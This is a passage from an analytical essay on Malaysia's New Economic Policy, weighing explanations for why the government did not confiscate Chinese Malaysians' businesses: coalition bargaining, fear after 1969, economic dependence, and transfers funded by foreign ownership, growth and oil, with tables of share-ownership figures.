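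The pledge's usefulness is harder to judge. It was part of a five-year plan, not a law, so a student or a builder who lost out could not sue the government for breaking it. It was useful mainly because Chinese politicians could quote it back at their partners, as both the MCA and Gerakan did in the mid-1970s. When the government repeated the pledge in 1976, the MCA's new president, Lee San Choon, welcomed it and said he trusted the government to keep to it "in spirit as well as in substance". Lee Hwok-Aun thinks the pledge also did damage, because it led Chinese and Indian Malaysians to expect that the NEP would leave their opportunities untouched, and they distrusted the government more when it did not.

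These changes mattered, but they moderated a policy that already stopped short of expropriation. Faaland explicitly preferred balanced participation to taking from non-Malays, and the department's directive ranked objectives without proposing any seizures. If the department had won every argument, Malaysia would probably have had tighter quotas and slower growth, but there is no sign that it would have confiscated Chinese firms. Thong was also a civil servant, not a party negotiator, so his achievements show that non-Malay officials had some influence inside the state, which is not quite the same as a deal between parties.

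### Tan Siew Sin at the finance ministry

The MCA was in a weak position to bargain. It had done disastrously in the 1969 election and briefly withdrew from the cabinet. Tan returned to the finance ministry in 1971, but his party lost its other posts connected with trade and industry. According to the historian Heng Pek Koon, whose research Lee Hwok-Aun follows here, Tan kept opposing measures to force companies to give up equity until illness made him resign in April 1974. UMNO then took over the finance ministry, and a year later Parliament passed the Industrial Co-ordination Act.

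Milne thought Tan's resignation was the turning point, after which the Chinese party lost most of its influence over economic policy. The order of events supports him and suggests that one well-placed minister had been holding back the more radical people in UMNO. But Tan had not held them back completely, since the trade ministry introduced its 30 per cent rule for new investments in April 1973, while he was still in office.

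Torii objects that Milne paid too much attention to relations between UMNO and the MCA and too little to the quarrels within UMNO. Razak had come to power through a compromise with supporters of Tunku Abdul Rahman, who remained strong in the party for several years. One of them held UMNO's third-highest post after the internal elections of both 1971 and 1972. Another was Khir Johari, the trade minister who had ruled out a law on share ownership. He also left his ministry in 1974, and his replacement, Hamzah Abu Samah, belonged to Razak's camp and took charge of the 1975 Act. Two opponents of compulsion, one Chinese and one Malay, lost the main economic ministries in the same year, and the timing alone cannot show whose departure mattered more.

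The period after the Chinese ministers were gone is a better test. If they had been the main restraint on the policy, it should have kept getting harsher, and many people expected it to. In October 1976 Gerakan reported a feeling among businesses that some officials wanted to reach the 30 per cent target within five years instead of fifteen, and in "each and every individual company".

A national ownership target was much less of a threat to Chinese owners than a target for every company would have been. The government could meet the national target through shares in foreign-owned plantations and new firms, without taking any from established Chinese family businesses. A target for every company would have forced those families to give up almost a third of their ownership.

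The government chose the milder course. The Third Malaysia Plan included an assurance against compulsory divestment. In July 1976, Hussein Onn, who had become prime minister when Razak died that January, told Parliament that the government would not apply the ownership ratio uniformly to individual companies. In 1977, after protests from business, the government amended the 1975 Act. By then, UMNO had held all the major economic ministries for three years.

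Torii gives the Chinese parties little credit for this retreat. He points to protests from companies, a sharp fall in investment, and a change in the balance of power in UMNO. After Razak's death, his rivals drove several of his closest associates out of their posts, and some were arrested on charges of conspiring with communists. These men were among the strongest Malay nationalists in the leadership, and Torii believes their removal helped weaken the policy, though he admits he cannot identify specific decisions they had influenced.

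### The enlarged coalition

While the MCA was losing ground, Razak brought most of the opposition into the government. The Alliance formed a coalition in Sarawak in 1970 with the mainly Chinese Sarawak United People's Party. Gerakan formed one with the Alliance in Penang in 1972, and the People's Progressive Party, which had campaigned for equal status for Chinese and Tamil, did the same in Perak. The Islamic party PAS, UMNO's main rival for Malay votes, joined at the beginning of 1973 and stayed until 1977. In 1974 the partners formally established the larger coalition, Barisan Nasional (the National Front), and that August they won 135 of the 154 seats in Parliament. The Democratic Action Party was the only large opposition party on the peninsula that stayed out.

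Mauzy (1978), in *Consociationalism and Coalition Politics in Malaysia*, studied this period through interviews with politicians and officials. "Consociational" is the political scientist Arend Lijphart's term for a system in which the leaders of a divided society share power and settle disputes among themselves. Mauzy concludes that the old Alliance followed Lijphart's model quite closely, and that the National Front was less democratic and more lopsided but still consociational. She argues that in a country like Malaysia, agreements between leaders are more likely to keep the peace when the government also restricts political competition. Wan Asna Wan Mohd Nor (1996), in *Malaysia*, similarly maintains that the coalition parties shared power despite UMNO's dominance, an arrangement she calls "asymmetric accommodation".

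The enlarged coalition included Gerakan, which former academics, trade unionists and opposition politicians had founded in 1968 as a party for all ethnic groups. It won control of Penang in its first election. Several founders left in 1971, and the party became more Chinese under Lim Chong Eu, a former president of the MCA.

Meanwhile, MCA members were fighting over the party's future. After the NEP began, some young English-educated professionals joined because they believed that only a united Chinese party inside the government could defend Chinese interests. They wanted to recruit ordinary voters as well as businessmen, as UMNO did among Malays. Their campaign alarmed UMNO and threatened Tan, who had supported them at first. The MCA expelled several of their leaders in 1973, and Gerakan took in some of the dissidents.

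Chinese Malaysians now had two parties speaking for them in the coalition. Lee Kam Hing finds that Gerakan could criticise the NEP more boldly than the MCA because it was smaller and less obviously Chinese, so UMNO did not take its statements as a challenge. But the two parties competed for the same voters and for favours from UMNO.

The size of the coalition further weakened the MCA and Gerakan. A majority in the 1974 Parliament was 78 seats, so the National Front could have lost 57 seats and still governed. Neither party could threaten to bring down the government by walking out.

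### Fear as the basis of an agreement

The bargain looks different if Chinese leaders mainly wanted protection from another riot. Dan Slater, a political scientist, makes an argument of this kind in *Ordering Power* (2010), which compares seven countries in South-East Asia. He argues that rich and powerful people usually resist giving a government more money or more control over them, so rulers have to win their support with privileges. These elites become more willing when they face unrest they do not believe they can manage by themselves. They may then form what Slater calls a "protection pact", a broad coalition of elites who support a stronger state and tighter authoritarian controls because they fear the alternative.

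On this reading, the killings of May 1969 persuaded both Malay and Chinese leaders that open electoral competition was too dangerous. A Chinese mine owner or banker could accept new regulations, and even the loss of some shares, for the sake of a government strong enough to prevent another 13 May. This kind of agreement does not depend on a steady supply of concessions, as a negotiated exchange of favours does, so it better explains the MCA's behaviour after 1974. The party stayed in the coalition even though it complained about the Industrial Co-ordination Act and a writer in its own newsletter said that the Act went against the promise to redistribute mainly through growth.

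Fear better explains why Chinese leaders put up with the policy than why UMNO held back. A stronger state could better protect Chinese property, but it could also confiscate it more easily. Soldiers were supposed to protect Chinese owners from mobs, but foreign reporters had seen them firing into Chinese shophouses. UMNO's leaders also took the finance ministry from the MCA and passed a law that the MCA's business supporters hated. Both actions made it harder for the MCA to keep its voters, which makes little sense if UMNO saw the party as a partner in a common defence.

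Slater mainly aims to explain why some states are strong and some authoritarian governments last. His argument can explain the safety of Chinese property only if UMNO's own leaders feared the disorder that large-scale confiscation might cause. They plausibly did, having just lived through the riots, but several of them had also risen to power because of the riots.

Pacts between leaders, such as the negotiated bargain and the protection pact, also do little to explain why ordinary Malays and Chinese did not fight again on the same scale, since leaders do not do most of the rioting. Maznah Mohamad (2005), in *Ethnicity and Inequality in Malaysia*, criticises the main accounts of the NEP for giving the state the central role in explaining ethnic relations.

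### What the Chinese parties could still offer

After 1974 the MCA had no economic ministry from which to delay measures and too few seats to bring down the government, but it still had votes. About half of Malay voters had abandoned the Alliance in 1969, so UMNO could not count on a united Malay electorate, and Chinese votes for the coalition were valuable in mixed constituencies. The MCA's weakness also gave it some leverage, because if UMNO humiliated it completely, its remaining supporters might move to the Democratic Action Party, which was harder to control. UMNO therefore had a reason to let the MCA win some concessions for its voters.

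The bargaining extended to education. Lee Hwok-Aun reports that a former head of the Economic Planning Unit said the government approved Tunku Abdul Rahman College, which catered mainly to Chinese students, in an unspoken trade for an institute of technology reserved for Bumiputera. Under Lee San Choon, the MCA expanded the college and took in Chinese students who could not get into the public universities. The party also started co-operatives and an investment company, Multi-Purpose Holdings. These projects helped some of the people whom the NEP excluded, but they suggest that the party had largely given up on changing the NEP's ethnic preferences.

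Big Chinese companies also seem to have concluded that the MCA could no longer protect them. Lee Kam Hing writes that they looked for patrons in UMNO after the MCA lost the finance ministry. Heng's study in *The Developing Economies* (1997) finds that the wealthiest Chinese businessmen prospered through such alliances.

The bargain view would also explain why the government protected Chinese businesses more than Chinese students. In the years around independence, the MCA drew its main support from merchants and traders, whose property the government promised not to touch. Families who wanted university places had less influence in the party. But the government may instead have responded to economic pressure. Companies could put off building factories until ministers changed the rules, while school-leavers without university places had nothing comparable to withhold. The government relaxed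 the Industrial Co-ordination Act within two years of its passage but kept the university quotas for decades, although Chinese parties complained about both.

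## The view that the majority needed Chinese business to keep investing

According to the economic explanation of Malaysia's restraint, Chinese owners' power to withhold investment protected their property better than any deal between parties. They could put off building a factory without the MCA's help. The government wanted jobs, tax revenue and fast growth, and confiscation would have ruined many of the firms it was counting on to provide them.

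Chinese firms did much of the country's everyday business. *From tin to Ali Baba's gold* (Chin 2007) reports that by 1955 the Chinese owned an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of manufacturing and construction, which were still minor industries. They also distributed the goods that European companies imported. In the 1960s they controlled nearly all the new banks, and Chinese contractors led construction on both state and private projects.

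If the government had seized a wholesaler's business, it would have gained a warehouse, some lorries and the stock. But much of the business's value lay in the owner's knowledge of which customers paid their debts and in the trust that led suppliers to deliver on credit. The state could not confiscate either, and it had few trained Bumiputera to replace the owner. By contrast, the trees on a rubber estate would keep yielding latex under a new owner.

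### Seizure and gradual taking compared

A hypothetical example shows when a government gains by leaving firms with their owners. Suppose a minority's firms will earn RM10 million next year, and their earnings will grow by 5 per cent a year as long as the owners run them. The government's discount rate is 10 per cent, so it values RM1.10 next year the same as RM1 today. The present value of an income that grows at a constant rate for ever is next year's income divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate.

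If the government takes a quarter of the earnings every year, it receives RM2.5 million next year, and the stream is worth 2.5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = RM50 million. If it seizes the firms, it keeps all their earnings, but its managers run the firms less well. If earnings fall to 40 per cent of their previous level and then grow by only 2 per cent a year, seizure is also worth 4 ÷ (0.10 − 0.02) = RM50 million.

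The table changes one assumption at a time. The values are in millions of ringgit.

| Assumption | Taking a quarter each year | Seizing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 50 |
| Seized firms keep 30% of their earnings, not 40% | 50 | 37.5 |
| The discount rate is 20%, not 10% | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| The government counts only the first 20 years | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| Owners invest less, and growth falls from 5% to 3% | 35.7 | 50 |

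Gradual taking is the better policy if seized firms would be managed badly enough, but an impatient government gains more from seizure. In the original example, seizure brings in more money every year for the first seventeen years, and gradual taking catches up only in the long run. A government that looked twenty years ahead, the length of the NEP, would therefore choose seizure unless it expected the seized firms to lose more than about 69 per cent of their earnings. A loss that large is more plausible for a trading company than for a tin mine.

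The last row of the table matters most for Malaysia. Gradual taking is valuable only if the owners keep investing, which they will do only if they expect the government to stop at a quarter. If the government raises its share to 30 per cent and growth stays at 5 per cent, the policy is worth RM60 million. But if nervous owners invest less and growth falls to 3 per cent, it is worth RM42.9 million, less than before the increase.

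UMNO had governed since independence and had good reason to expect to govern for decades, so the party could be patient. Its ambitious politicians had less time, because they had to win over Malay delegates every few years, even after the party lengthened the term of its Supreme Council from one year to three in 1971, as Torii notes. Those delegates were more likely to reward a visible gain for Malays than a factory that might open in a decade. This may be why UMNO adopted a policy that frightened investors and then spent years softening it.

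### The dispute over the Industrial Co-ordination Act

The 1975 Act is a good test of the economic explanation because it applied to existing factories. Manufacturers objected above all to the discretion it gave officials. According to *The Rights of Manufacturers in Malaysia under the Industrial Co-ordination Act 1975*, it would probably be lawful for a licensing officer to make a company use a particular haulier, buy its raw materials from a particular body or hand over its marketing rights. The article argues that the courts would strike down conditions plainly designed to drive a manufacturer out of business, and might award compensation, but no owner could be sure of that in advance. Parliament added a right of appeal to the minister in 1977, yet the law described the minister's decision as "final". According to the article, this wording would probably not prevent the courts from reviewing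 the decision.

Small and medium-sized family firms had the most to fear. Ng explains that their owners had built them through years of long hours and risk, and now had to take in partners from outside the family who had a different language and religion. Large companies minded less, since they were used to outside shareholders and could issue new shares as they expanded.

Ng writes that Chinese complaints "often went unheard". Torii's account suggests that the government heard them but gave way only in part. Opposition from Chinese businesses and multinational companies led it to delay the Act until May 1976, and within months it was considering changes. Amendments in 1977 and 1979 doubled the exemption limit for shareholders' funds to RM500,000 and let a manufacturer obtain one licence for a series of products instead of one for each. In October 1979 the government also cut company tax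 for firms that had met their NEP targets, rewarding some of the compliance it had tried to compel. Manufacturers that needed a licence still had to meet a Bumiputera ownership condition.

Mahathir Mohamad, the minister responsible for the 1979 changes, belonged to the group of younger UMNO politicians that had pressed for the Act. He took over the trade ministry in 1978 with the task of reviving investment, which had been weak since 1975. He did not favour laissez-faire, so his change of course is better evidence of economic pressure than the same decision by an opponent of the Act would have been.

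*Industrial Development and Equity Distribution in Malaysian Manufacturing* (Lee Hwok-Aun, 2002) reproduces annual figures for the share capital of approved manufacturing projects. The table gives these figures for selected years, in millions of ringgit.

| Year | Bumiputera | Other Malaysians | Foreigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 236 | 173 | 155 | 565 |
| 1977 | 151 | 99 | 108 | 358 |
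| 1979 | 579 | 180 | 496 | 1,255 |
| 1985 | 993 | 506 | 325 | 1,824 |
| 1987 | 450 | 328 | 751 | 1,529 |
| 1990 | 1,929 | 1,522 | 6,228 | 9,679 |

The Act probably deepened the fall in planned investment between 1975 and 1977, especially among Chinese owners, but it is unlikely to have caused all of it. Planned investment by non-Bumiputera Malaysians fell by 43 per cent, which fits the story of an investors' protest, but Bumiputera investment also fell by 36 per cent and foreign investment by 31 per cent. Even projects with a Bumiputera majority shrank by about a third. The world economy had just been through a severe recession, which would have discouraged investors under any law.

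Approved investment then recovered strongly, mostly without Chinese Malaysians. By 1979 the total was more than double its 1975 level, while the non-Bumiputera figure had risen only slightly, before allowing for inflation, and its share had fallen from 31 to 14 per cent. The figures cover only planned manufacturing projects, so they exclude firms too small to need a licence and Chinese investment in shops, housing or banks. Still, they show that manufacturing could expand quickly even when Chinese investors held back.

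### How Chinese firms adapted

Some owners moved their money abroad. The American bank Morgan Guaranty estimated that US$12 billion (over RM24 billion at the exchange rates of the time) left Malaysia between 1975 and 1984, and more than half of it is thought to have belonged to Chinese Malaysians. By Lee's figures, all the manufacturing projects approved in those ten years had a combined share capital of about RM10 billion. Estimates of capital flight are rough because people who move money abroad seldom report it, and some of this money would have gone abroad anyway to earn a better return. But even half the estimated outflow would have been a serious loss to a country trying to industrialise.

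Far more owners stayed in Malaysia and rearranged their businesses. Many put their money into property development, finance or trade, which the Act did not cover and where profits came faster. Chin reports that scores of companies kept their capital just below the limit at which they would have had to offer shares to Bumiputera. Others, according to Ng, split one company into two or more. These owners kept control, but their factories were often too small to produce cheaply. Malaysia lost the larger companies that some of them would have built, a loss not included in estimates of capital flight.

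Companies that did issue the shares often gave up less control than the government intended. The new Bumiputera shareholders usually bought at a heavy discount, and Lee writes that many soon sold at a profit. Those who joined the board seldom helped to run the company, partly because they lacked experience and, in some cases, interest. By the 1980s more Bumiputera directors were capable managers and wanted real influence over company decisions.

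Ali-Baba arrangements did much the same for licences and contracts, especially in construction and transport. Jomo notes that these partnerships caused considerable resentment, especially among people without access to such opportunities. The partnerships' reputation among Malays later improved. In January 1992 a Bumiputera economic congress passed a resolution supporting Ali-Baba companies, by which it meant joint ventures that Malays and Chinese managed as equals.

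These workarounds made the NEP easier for Chinese owners to tolerate. When a firm officially gave up 30 per cent of its shares but kept its managers and chose its own Malay partner, its owner lost much less than 30 per cent of what the firm had been worth to him. In terms of the invented example, the workarounds reduced the government's effective share and gave owners a reason to keep investing.

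Chinese traders sometimes fought back openly. When Bumiputera businesses tried, with government support, to cut them off from the fruit market, the traders organised a boycott. This worked well in a trade where Chinese merchants controlled both wholesale and retail, the kind of dependence that the economic explanation is based on. A boycott would have worked less well against a foreign electronics factory that exported everything it made.

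In 1975 the MCA founded Multi-Purpose Holdings to pool Chinese investors' savings in a company on the scale of the state enterprises. Chinese clans and associations also set up holding companies. Like most Chinese companies at the time, these companies avoided manufacturing and concentrated on commerce and property. Multi-Purpose Holdings grew quickly through takeovers but lost heavily in the recession of the mid-1980s, and the MCA had lost control of it by the end of the decade. The wealthiest businessmen's groups, Kuok Brothers and Hong Leong, instead accepted the NEP's ownership rules, formed joint ventures with Malay conglomerates and gained more freedom to expand.

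### The recession of the mid-1980s

In the second half of 1984 Malaysia entered its worst recession since independence. In 1985 the economy shrank by 1 per cent and manufacturing output fell by 6.9 per cent. By Ng's figures, private investment fell by 8.1 per cent in 1985 and 16.7 per cent in 1986, leaving it almost a quarter below its 1984 level. Brown, in *Balancing the Risks of Corrective Surgery*, argues that Chinese Malaysians had generally tolerated redistribution while the economy grew fast, and that the recession made them more aware of their grievances.

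Public investment fell even faster than private investment in 1985, so Chinese discontent was not the main cause of the recession. But the government had borrowed too heavily to end the recession by spending more, so it depended on private investors more than at any time since the NEP began. Mahathir, by now prime minister, relaxed the rules. In 1985 and 1987 the government drastically eased the conditions for a manufacturing licence. In 1986 it allowed foreigners to own all of a company that exported at least half of its output, down from 80 per cent. The investment authority promised to apply the NEP's rules to other foreign ventures "without undue rigidity".

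These measures relaxed only part of the NEP, though people often describe them as a suspension of it. The government kept its aim of 30 per cent Bumiputera ownership by 1990 and its preferences in university admissions and public employment. It offered the new terms for foreign ownership only until the end of 1990. The most useful change for many Chinese manufacturers was a higher exemption limit, which freed a large number of small and medium-sized firms from having to offer shares to Bumiputera.

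The relaxation reduced Malay ownership in new manufacturing projects. The Bumiputera share of the capital in approved projects fell from 54 per cent in 1985 to 14 per cent in 1989. Lee calculates that projects with a Bumiputera majority accounted for 2 per cent of the capital in 1989. UMNO let the Bumiputera share fall in manufacturing, the sector the 1975 Act had been designed to change, so that factories would be built. It did not give up on redistribution, and soon began to sell state enterprises to Bumiputera businesspeople.

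This is the best evidence for the economic explanation. The government tightened control over manufacturers when it was confident of growth, and loosened it when investment fell and it was short of money of its own. Heng Pek Koon, in *The Developing Economies*, also treats the liberalisation as UMNO's pragmatic response to the recession. But foreign investors responded most. Their approved capital was 19 times as large in 1990 as in 1985, while that of non-Bumiputera Malaysians was three times as large. Foreigners also had their own reasons to invest, because the Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese currencies had risen and companies from those countries were looking for cheaper places to produce.

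### Jesudason's objection

The sociologist James Jesudason challenged the idea that the government put growth first. In *Ethnicity and the Economy* (1989), he concluded that it had sacrificed long-term growth to short-term gains for Malays. *Spatial Division and Ethnic Exclusion* (Voon 2002) summarises his explanation, which was that Malay politicians and non-Malay business owners could not develop lasting common interests because Malays felt too insecure and their leaders competed too hard with one another for power. If so, UMNO's leaders cannot have protected Chinese business simply because they valued its contribution to the economy.

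Much of the record supports him. From the start, the government treated foreign exporters better than Chinese family firms. It let foreigners own all of a factory that exported at least 80 per cent of its output, while a Chinese manufacturer selling inside Malaysia had to find Bumiputera shareholders. Torii finds that most of the relief in the late 1970s also went to exporters. Lee adds that the government welcomed foreign capital partly to counterbalance Chinese capital.

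The heavy industry programme of the early 1980s shows even more clearly that Mahathir's government cared about more than output. The government built steel and car plants with Japanese partners and loans from Japanese banks, and largely left Chinese companies out. Several Chinese Malaysian firms already assembled cars with foreign manufacturers and had skills that the national car company, Proton, could have used, but Proton passed them over as subcontractors.

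Jesudason's argument weakens the claim that UMNO needed Chinese Malaysians to invest more. It does less to weaken the claim that destroying their existing businesses would have done UMNO too much harm. A Japanese electronics company could create thousands of factory jobs, but it would not take over the village shops, lend to smallholders or repair the buses. Relying on foreign investors allowed the government to ignore Chinese investors for years at a time, but it also gave the government another reason to respect property, because foreign companies might well have built their factories elsewhere if Malaysia had confiscated the property of its own citizens.

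The government also could not do without Chinese managers altogether. Perwaja Steel, one of the largest projects in the heavy industry programme, was supposed to help train a new class of Malay industrialists. By the end of the 1980s, a Chinese manager had replaced the Malay who ran it.

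## The view that foreign owners and economic growth paid for the transfer

The third explanation for the government's restraint is that UMNO could promise Malays a much larger share of the economy without taking it from Chinese Malaysians. When the NEP began, foreigners owned almost two-thirds of the share capital of Malaysian companies and had no vote in Malaysian elections. On this view, British plantation and mining companies had more to give up than Chinese Malaysians did. As long as the economy grew fast, owners could also end up with more than they started with even if their percentage fell.

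### What each group owned in 1970 and 1990

The official figures that Jomo reproduces fit this explanation well. The table gives each group's holdings at par value, in millions of ringgit and as a percentage of the total.

| Owners | 1970 (RM million) | 1970 (%) | 1990 (RM million) | 1990 (%) | 1990 holdings as a multiple of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera | 126 | 2.4 | 20,878 | 19.3 | 166 |
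| Other Malaysians | 1,827 | 34.3 | 59,974 | 55.3 | 33 |
| – of which Chinese | 1,451 | 27.2 | 49,297 | 45.5 | 34 |
| Foreigners | 3,377 | 63.4 | 27,526 | 25.4 | 8 |
| Total | 5,329 | 100 | 108,377 | 100 | 20 |

The category "Other Malaysians" is mainly Chinese owners but also includes Indians, foreigners who live in Malaysia, and companies whose real owners are unknown.

Between 1970 and 1990, foreign owners' portion of company shares fell by 38 percentage points, while the Bumiputera portion rose by 17 points and that of other Malaysians by 21. Chinese Malaysians therefore increased their portion under a policy that the government had designed to narrow their lead. Their lead over Bumiputera still narrowed in relative terms, from more than eleven ringgit of shares for every ringgit in Bumiputera hands in 1970 to a little over two in 1990.

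The planners had wanted other Malaysians to own 40 per cent by 1990. According to *Imperial icons to Malaysian flagships*, an article on the website Economic History of Malaysia, other Malaysians already owned that much by 1980. Jomo puts their 1980 share higher, at 44.6 per cent.

Foreign owners' holdings also grew in ringgit because total share capital grew by a larger factor than the foreign percentage fell. The total grew by a factor of 20 while the foreign percentage fell by a factor of 2.5, so foreign holdings grew eightfold.

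Some of that growth was inflation. The official poverty lines that Jomo cites imply that consumer prices in 1987 were about 2.2 times their 1970 level. If they had reached 2.5 times that level by 1990, foreign holdings would still have more than tripled in real terms, and those of other Malaysians would have grown thirteenfold. Par values are also a rough guide to wealth, since the total rises whenever a family business becomes a limited company. But the growth was large enough that even a sizeable error would not erase it.

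Without economic growth, the same transfer would have hurt existing owners far more. The Bumiputera gain of 17 percentage points equalled about RM900 million of the share capital in 1970. If the total had never grown, a transfer of that size would have taken almost half of other Malaysians' holdings if they had supplied it all, or about 27 per cent of foreigners' holdings if foreigners had.

The timing also fits. Between 1970 and 1985 the foreign share dropped from 63.4 to 26 per cent and the Bumiputera share rose from 2.4 to 19.1 per cent. Then both almost stopped changing. Foreigners now held less than the 30 per cent planners had intended to leave them, so a further rise in the Bumiputera share would probably have had to come from other Malaysians. The government accepted a shortfall of almost 11 points instead. The recession of the mid-1980s and looser rules for investors also help to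 explain why the transfer stalled, so a shortage of foreign companies for the state to buy was not the only cause.

### How the state bought British companies

Gomez writes that before 1969 UMNO's leaders protected British firms to stop Chinese businessmen from acquiring more of the economy. Under the NEP the government began to buy these firms, especially those with a large presence in important industries, in competition with Chinese buyers. According to EHM's article, Malaysian Chinese success in accumulating assets and the rivalry between the ethnic groups pushed the government to pursue British companies more aggressively.

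The most famous purchase was the Guthrie Corporation, the leading British rubber and palm oil company in Malaysia. Its shares traded in London, where anyone with enough money could buy control of its Malaysian estates. PNB, the state company that ran the unit trusts for Bumiputera savers, had two reasons to want it. The Fourth Malaysia Plan had just shown that Bumiputera ownership was almost four percentage points behind schedule. PNB's unit trusts were also so popular that it urgently needed good companies to put into them.

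PNB bought control of Guthrie in a dawn raid on 7 September 1981, less than two months after Mahathir became prime minister. In a dawn raid, the buyer's brokers approach the large shareholders as soon as the market opens and buy as many shares as they can before the company's directors can organise a defence or find another bidder. The raid lasted under four hours, according to *The 'Unfinished Business' of Malaysia's Decolonisation* (2009), which calls it the most dramatic Malaysian acquisition of a foreign company in this period. Malaysiakini's *London 'dawn raid'* reports that PNB bought 50.41 per cent of Guthrie's share capital.

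Many Malaysians still celebrate the raid as a late victory over colonialism. Malaysiakini's column argues that it was a victory for the government but not for the estate workers. PNB now owned the company, but a rubber tapper's job depended little on whether the owner was in London or Kuala Lumpur.

Guthrie's shareholders sold on an open exchange at a market price they were free to refuse, as did the other foreign owners whose shares state agencies bought on the market. The NEP may have affected those prices, however. Investors who expected Malaysia to make business harder for British planters would have valued plantation companies at less, but a state agency in a hurry to buy such companies may have pushed their prices up. Foreign manufacturers that sold their goods inside Malaysia had a clearer grievance, because they had to issue new shares to Bumiputera, often at a discount.

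Foreign owners received the market price for their companies, and the money came from Malaysian taxpayers, Bumiputera savers and the state's other sources of income. It is therefore misleading to say that foreign owners paid for this part of the transfer.

### Money from oil

One of those other sources was oil. Parliament created Petronas in 1974 and gave it ownership of the country's oil and gas. Foreign companies that had held concessions had to become its contractors in return for a share of the output. World oil prices had roughly quadrupled in the previous year, and they rose steeply again at the end of the decade.

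Oil was close to ideal for a government that wanted to enrich one group without visibly impoverishing another, because no Malaysian shopkeeper or manufacturer had to give up income for the state to receive it. Petronas could also create business for Bumiputera firms by awarding them contracts and licences in a new industry where Chinese Malaysians had no established position to lose.

Oil money is hard to trace to particular share purchases because much of it went into the general budget along with ordinary taxes. It did not cover all the costs, which included the losses of public enterprises, and the government still borrowed heavily in the early 1980s. The oil also belonged to the whole country, and money spent on shares for Bumiputera could not be spent on schools or hospitals that everyone could use, although people would have noticed this loss less quickly than a new tax.

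The oil industry is also an exception to the rule that foreign owners sold at market prices. The companies kept a profitable business, but an act of Parliament took away their concessions and they could not refuse.

### The dispute over the ownership figures

All these calculations rely on the official tables, which Malaysians have argued about for decades. The figures matter because governments have used the shortfall from the 30 per cent target to justify extending the preferences. Much of the argument is about how to value shares, whom to count as the owner when the register does not show who it is, and how to count state-owned companies.

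The official tables value shares at par. Effendi Norwawi (2006), a minister in the prime minister's department, defended this in *Equity Ownership in the Corporate Sector*, arguing that every company's shares have a par value, while only listed companies' shares have a market price. The government's 2004 figures covered 609,595 companies. Only 40 per cent of them had filed their annual returns on time, though these accounted for 70 per cent of the share capital. Officials used the previous year's returns for the rest.

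Using market prices gives a different result. Jomo cites a study of listed companies that used ownership data up to September 1988 and share prices from March 1989.

| Owners of listed shares | At par value | At market value |
|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Other Malaysians | 41.9% | 33.3% |
| Foreigners | 28.7% | 32.2% |

For each ringgit of par value, Bumiputera shares were worth almost 50% more than those of other Malaysians. According to Jomo, this was because the government had concentrated on large companies with few competitors, and then favoured them when it handed out business opportunities.

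The choice of companies made an even bigger difference than the choice of prices. In the same year, the official figure for Bumiputera ownership of all companies, at par value, was 19.4 per cent. Counting only listed companies raised it by 10 points, and using market prices instead of par values added another 5. Chinese Malaysians owned a great many small, unlisted firms, so a table of listed companies understates their share of ownership.

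The second problem is anonymous ownership. A nominee company holds shares in its own name for someone else. In 2004 nominees held 25.9 per cent of all share capital. In 2005 officials asked 359 of them whom they were acting for, and the 179 that replied held about three-quarters of the nominee shares. The official tables also once had a separate category for "locally controlled companies", whose owners officials could not trace to any ethnic group.

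Some analysts suspect that Malay politicians who want to conceal their business interests own many of these shares. Jomo finds no evidence that could settle the matter. He calculates that excluding anonymous holdings raises the Bumiputera share in 1988 from 19.4 to 24.7 per cent. Concealed ownership was still a problem in 2023, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim announced a review of company law after a sharp increase in cases where nominees turned out not to be the true owners, according to The Star's *PM* (2023).

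The claim that Chinese Malaysians gained also depends on how officials classified anonymous holdings. The recorded Chinese share rose from 33.4 per cent in 1985 to 45.5 per cent in 1990, but almost all of this increase came from reclassification. Locally controlled companies held 11.8 per cent of share capital in 1985, and by 1990 officials had assigned most such holdings to Chinese owners.

The tables for 1969 and 1985 are easier to compare because both list locally controlled companies separately. Between those years the identified Chinese share rose from 22.8 to 33.4 per cent. Even if Chinese owners held every anonymous share in 1969 and none in 1985, their share slipped from 35 to 33.4 per cent while their combined holdings grew from RM1.6 billion to RM26 billion.

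Chinese Malaysians lost influence in ways that the ownership percentages don't show. Jomo notes that Chinese companies had limited control over banking, international trade and the production of raw materials, where the state had taken over from the British. A Chinese family could therefore still depend on a state bank for loans, even if it owned more than ever.

### The estimate of 45 per cent

The biggest dispute was over how to treat government shares. The official tables count shares that trust agencies hold for Bumiputera but have left out all other government holdings since 1969. This omission made little difference when the government owned 0.5 per cent of share capital, but it matters a good deal now that companies with the state as their main shareholder reportedly make up 40 per cent of the stock market. Lee Hwok-Aun gives the 40 per cent figure in a 2021 paper on the ownership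 target.

In 2006 a research centre at the Asian Strategy and Leadership Institute, a Malaysian think tank, estimated that Bumiputera already owned 45 per cent of corporate equity, compared with the official figure of 18.9 per cent. The centre looked at about 1,000 listed companies worth RM715.4 billion at market prices. It counted 70 per cent of the government's shares as Bumiputera-owned, which raised its estimate.

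The prime minister, Abdullah Badawi, rejected the estimate. According to the columnist Wong Chun Wai, Abdullah objected that the official figure covered 600,000 companies and that government-linked companies were not Bumiputera companies, since their profits went to the Treasury to benefit the whole country. The institute's president, Mirzan Mahathir, then called his own researchers' methods and assumptions flawed. A day later, the centre's director, Lim Teck Ghee, resigned but stood by the report (Surin, Puah, Ram and colleagues, 2006, *Lim stands by report, quits Asli*).

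Within weeks the government contradicted itself. In November the deputy finance minister put Bumiputera ownership of listed companies at 36.64 per cent, or RM78.4 billion, according to The Star's *Bumis own 36% of share value in listed companies* (2006). Effendi Norwawi corrected this to 21.8 per cent, or RM44 billion, explaining that the higher figure included many shares belonging to nominees and the government. Both figures imply a total of a little over RM200 billion, less than a third of the market value that the think tank had used. Both politicians were evidently valuing the shares at close to par value, and they disagreed about who owned them.

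Abdullah's argument about government-linked companies is reasonable when applied to their profits, because the Treasury can spend the money on anyone. It is weaker when applied to control, because UMNO politicians decided who ran these companies, and Gomez describes how a class of professional Bumiputera managers came to head the largest of them. Comparisons of the groups' wealth should probably leave out most government shares, unlike comparisons of their control over big business.

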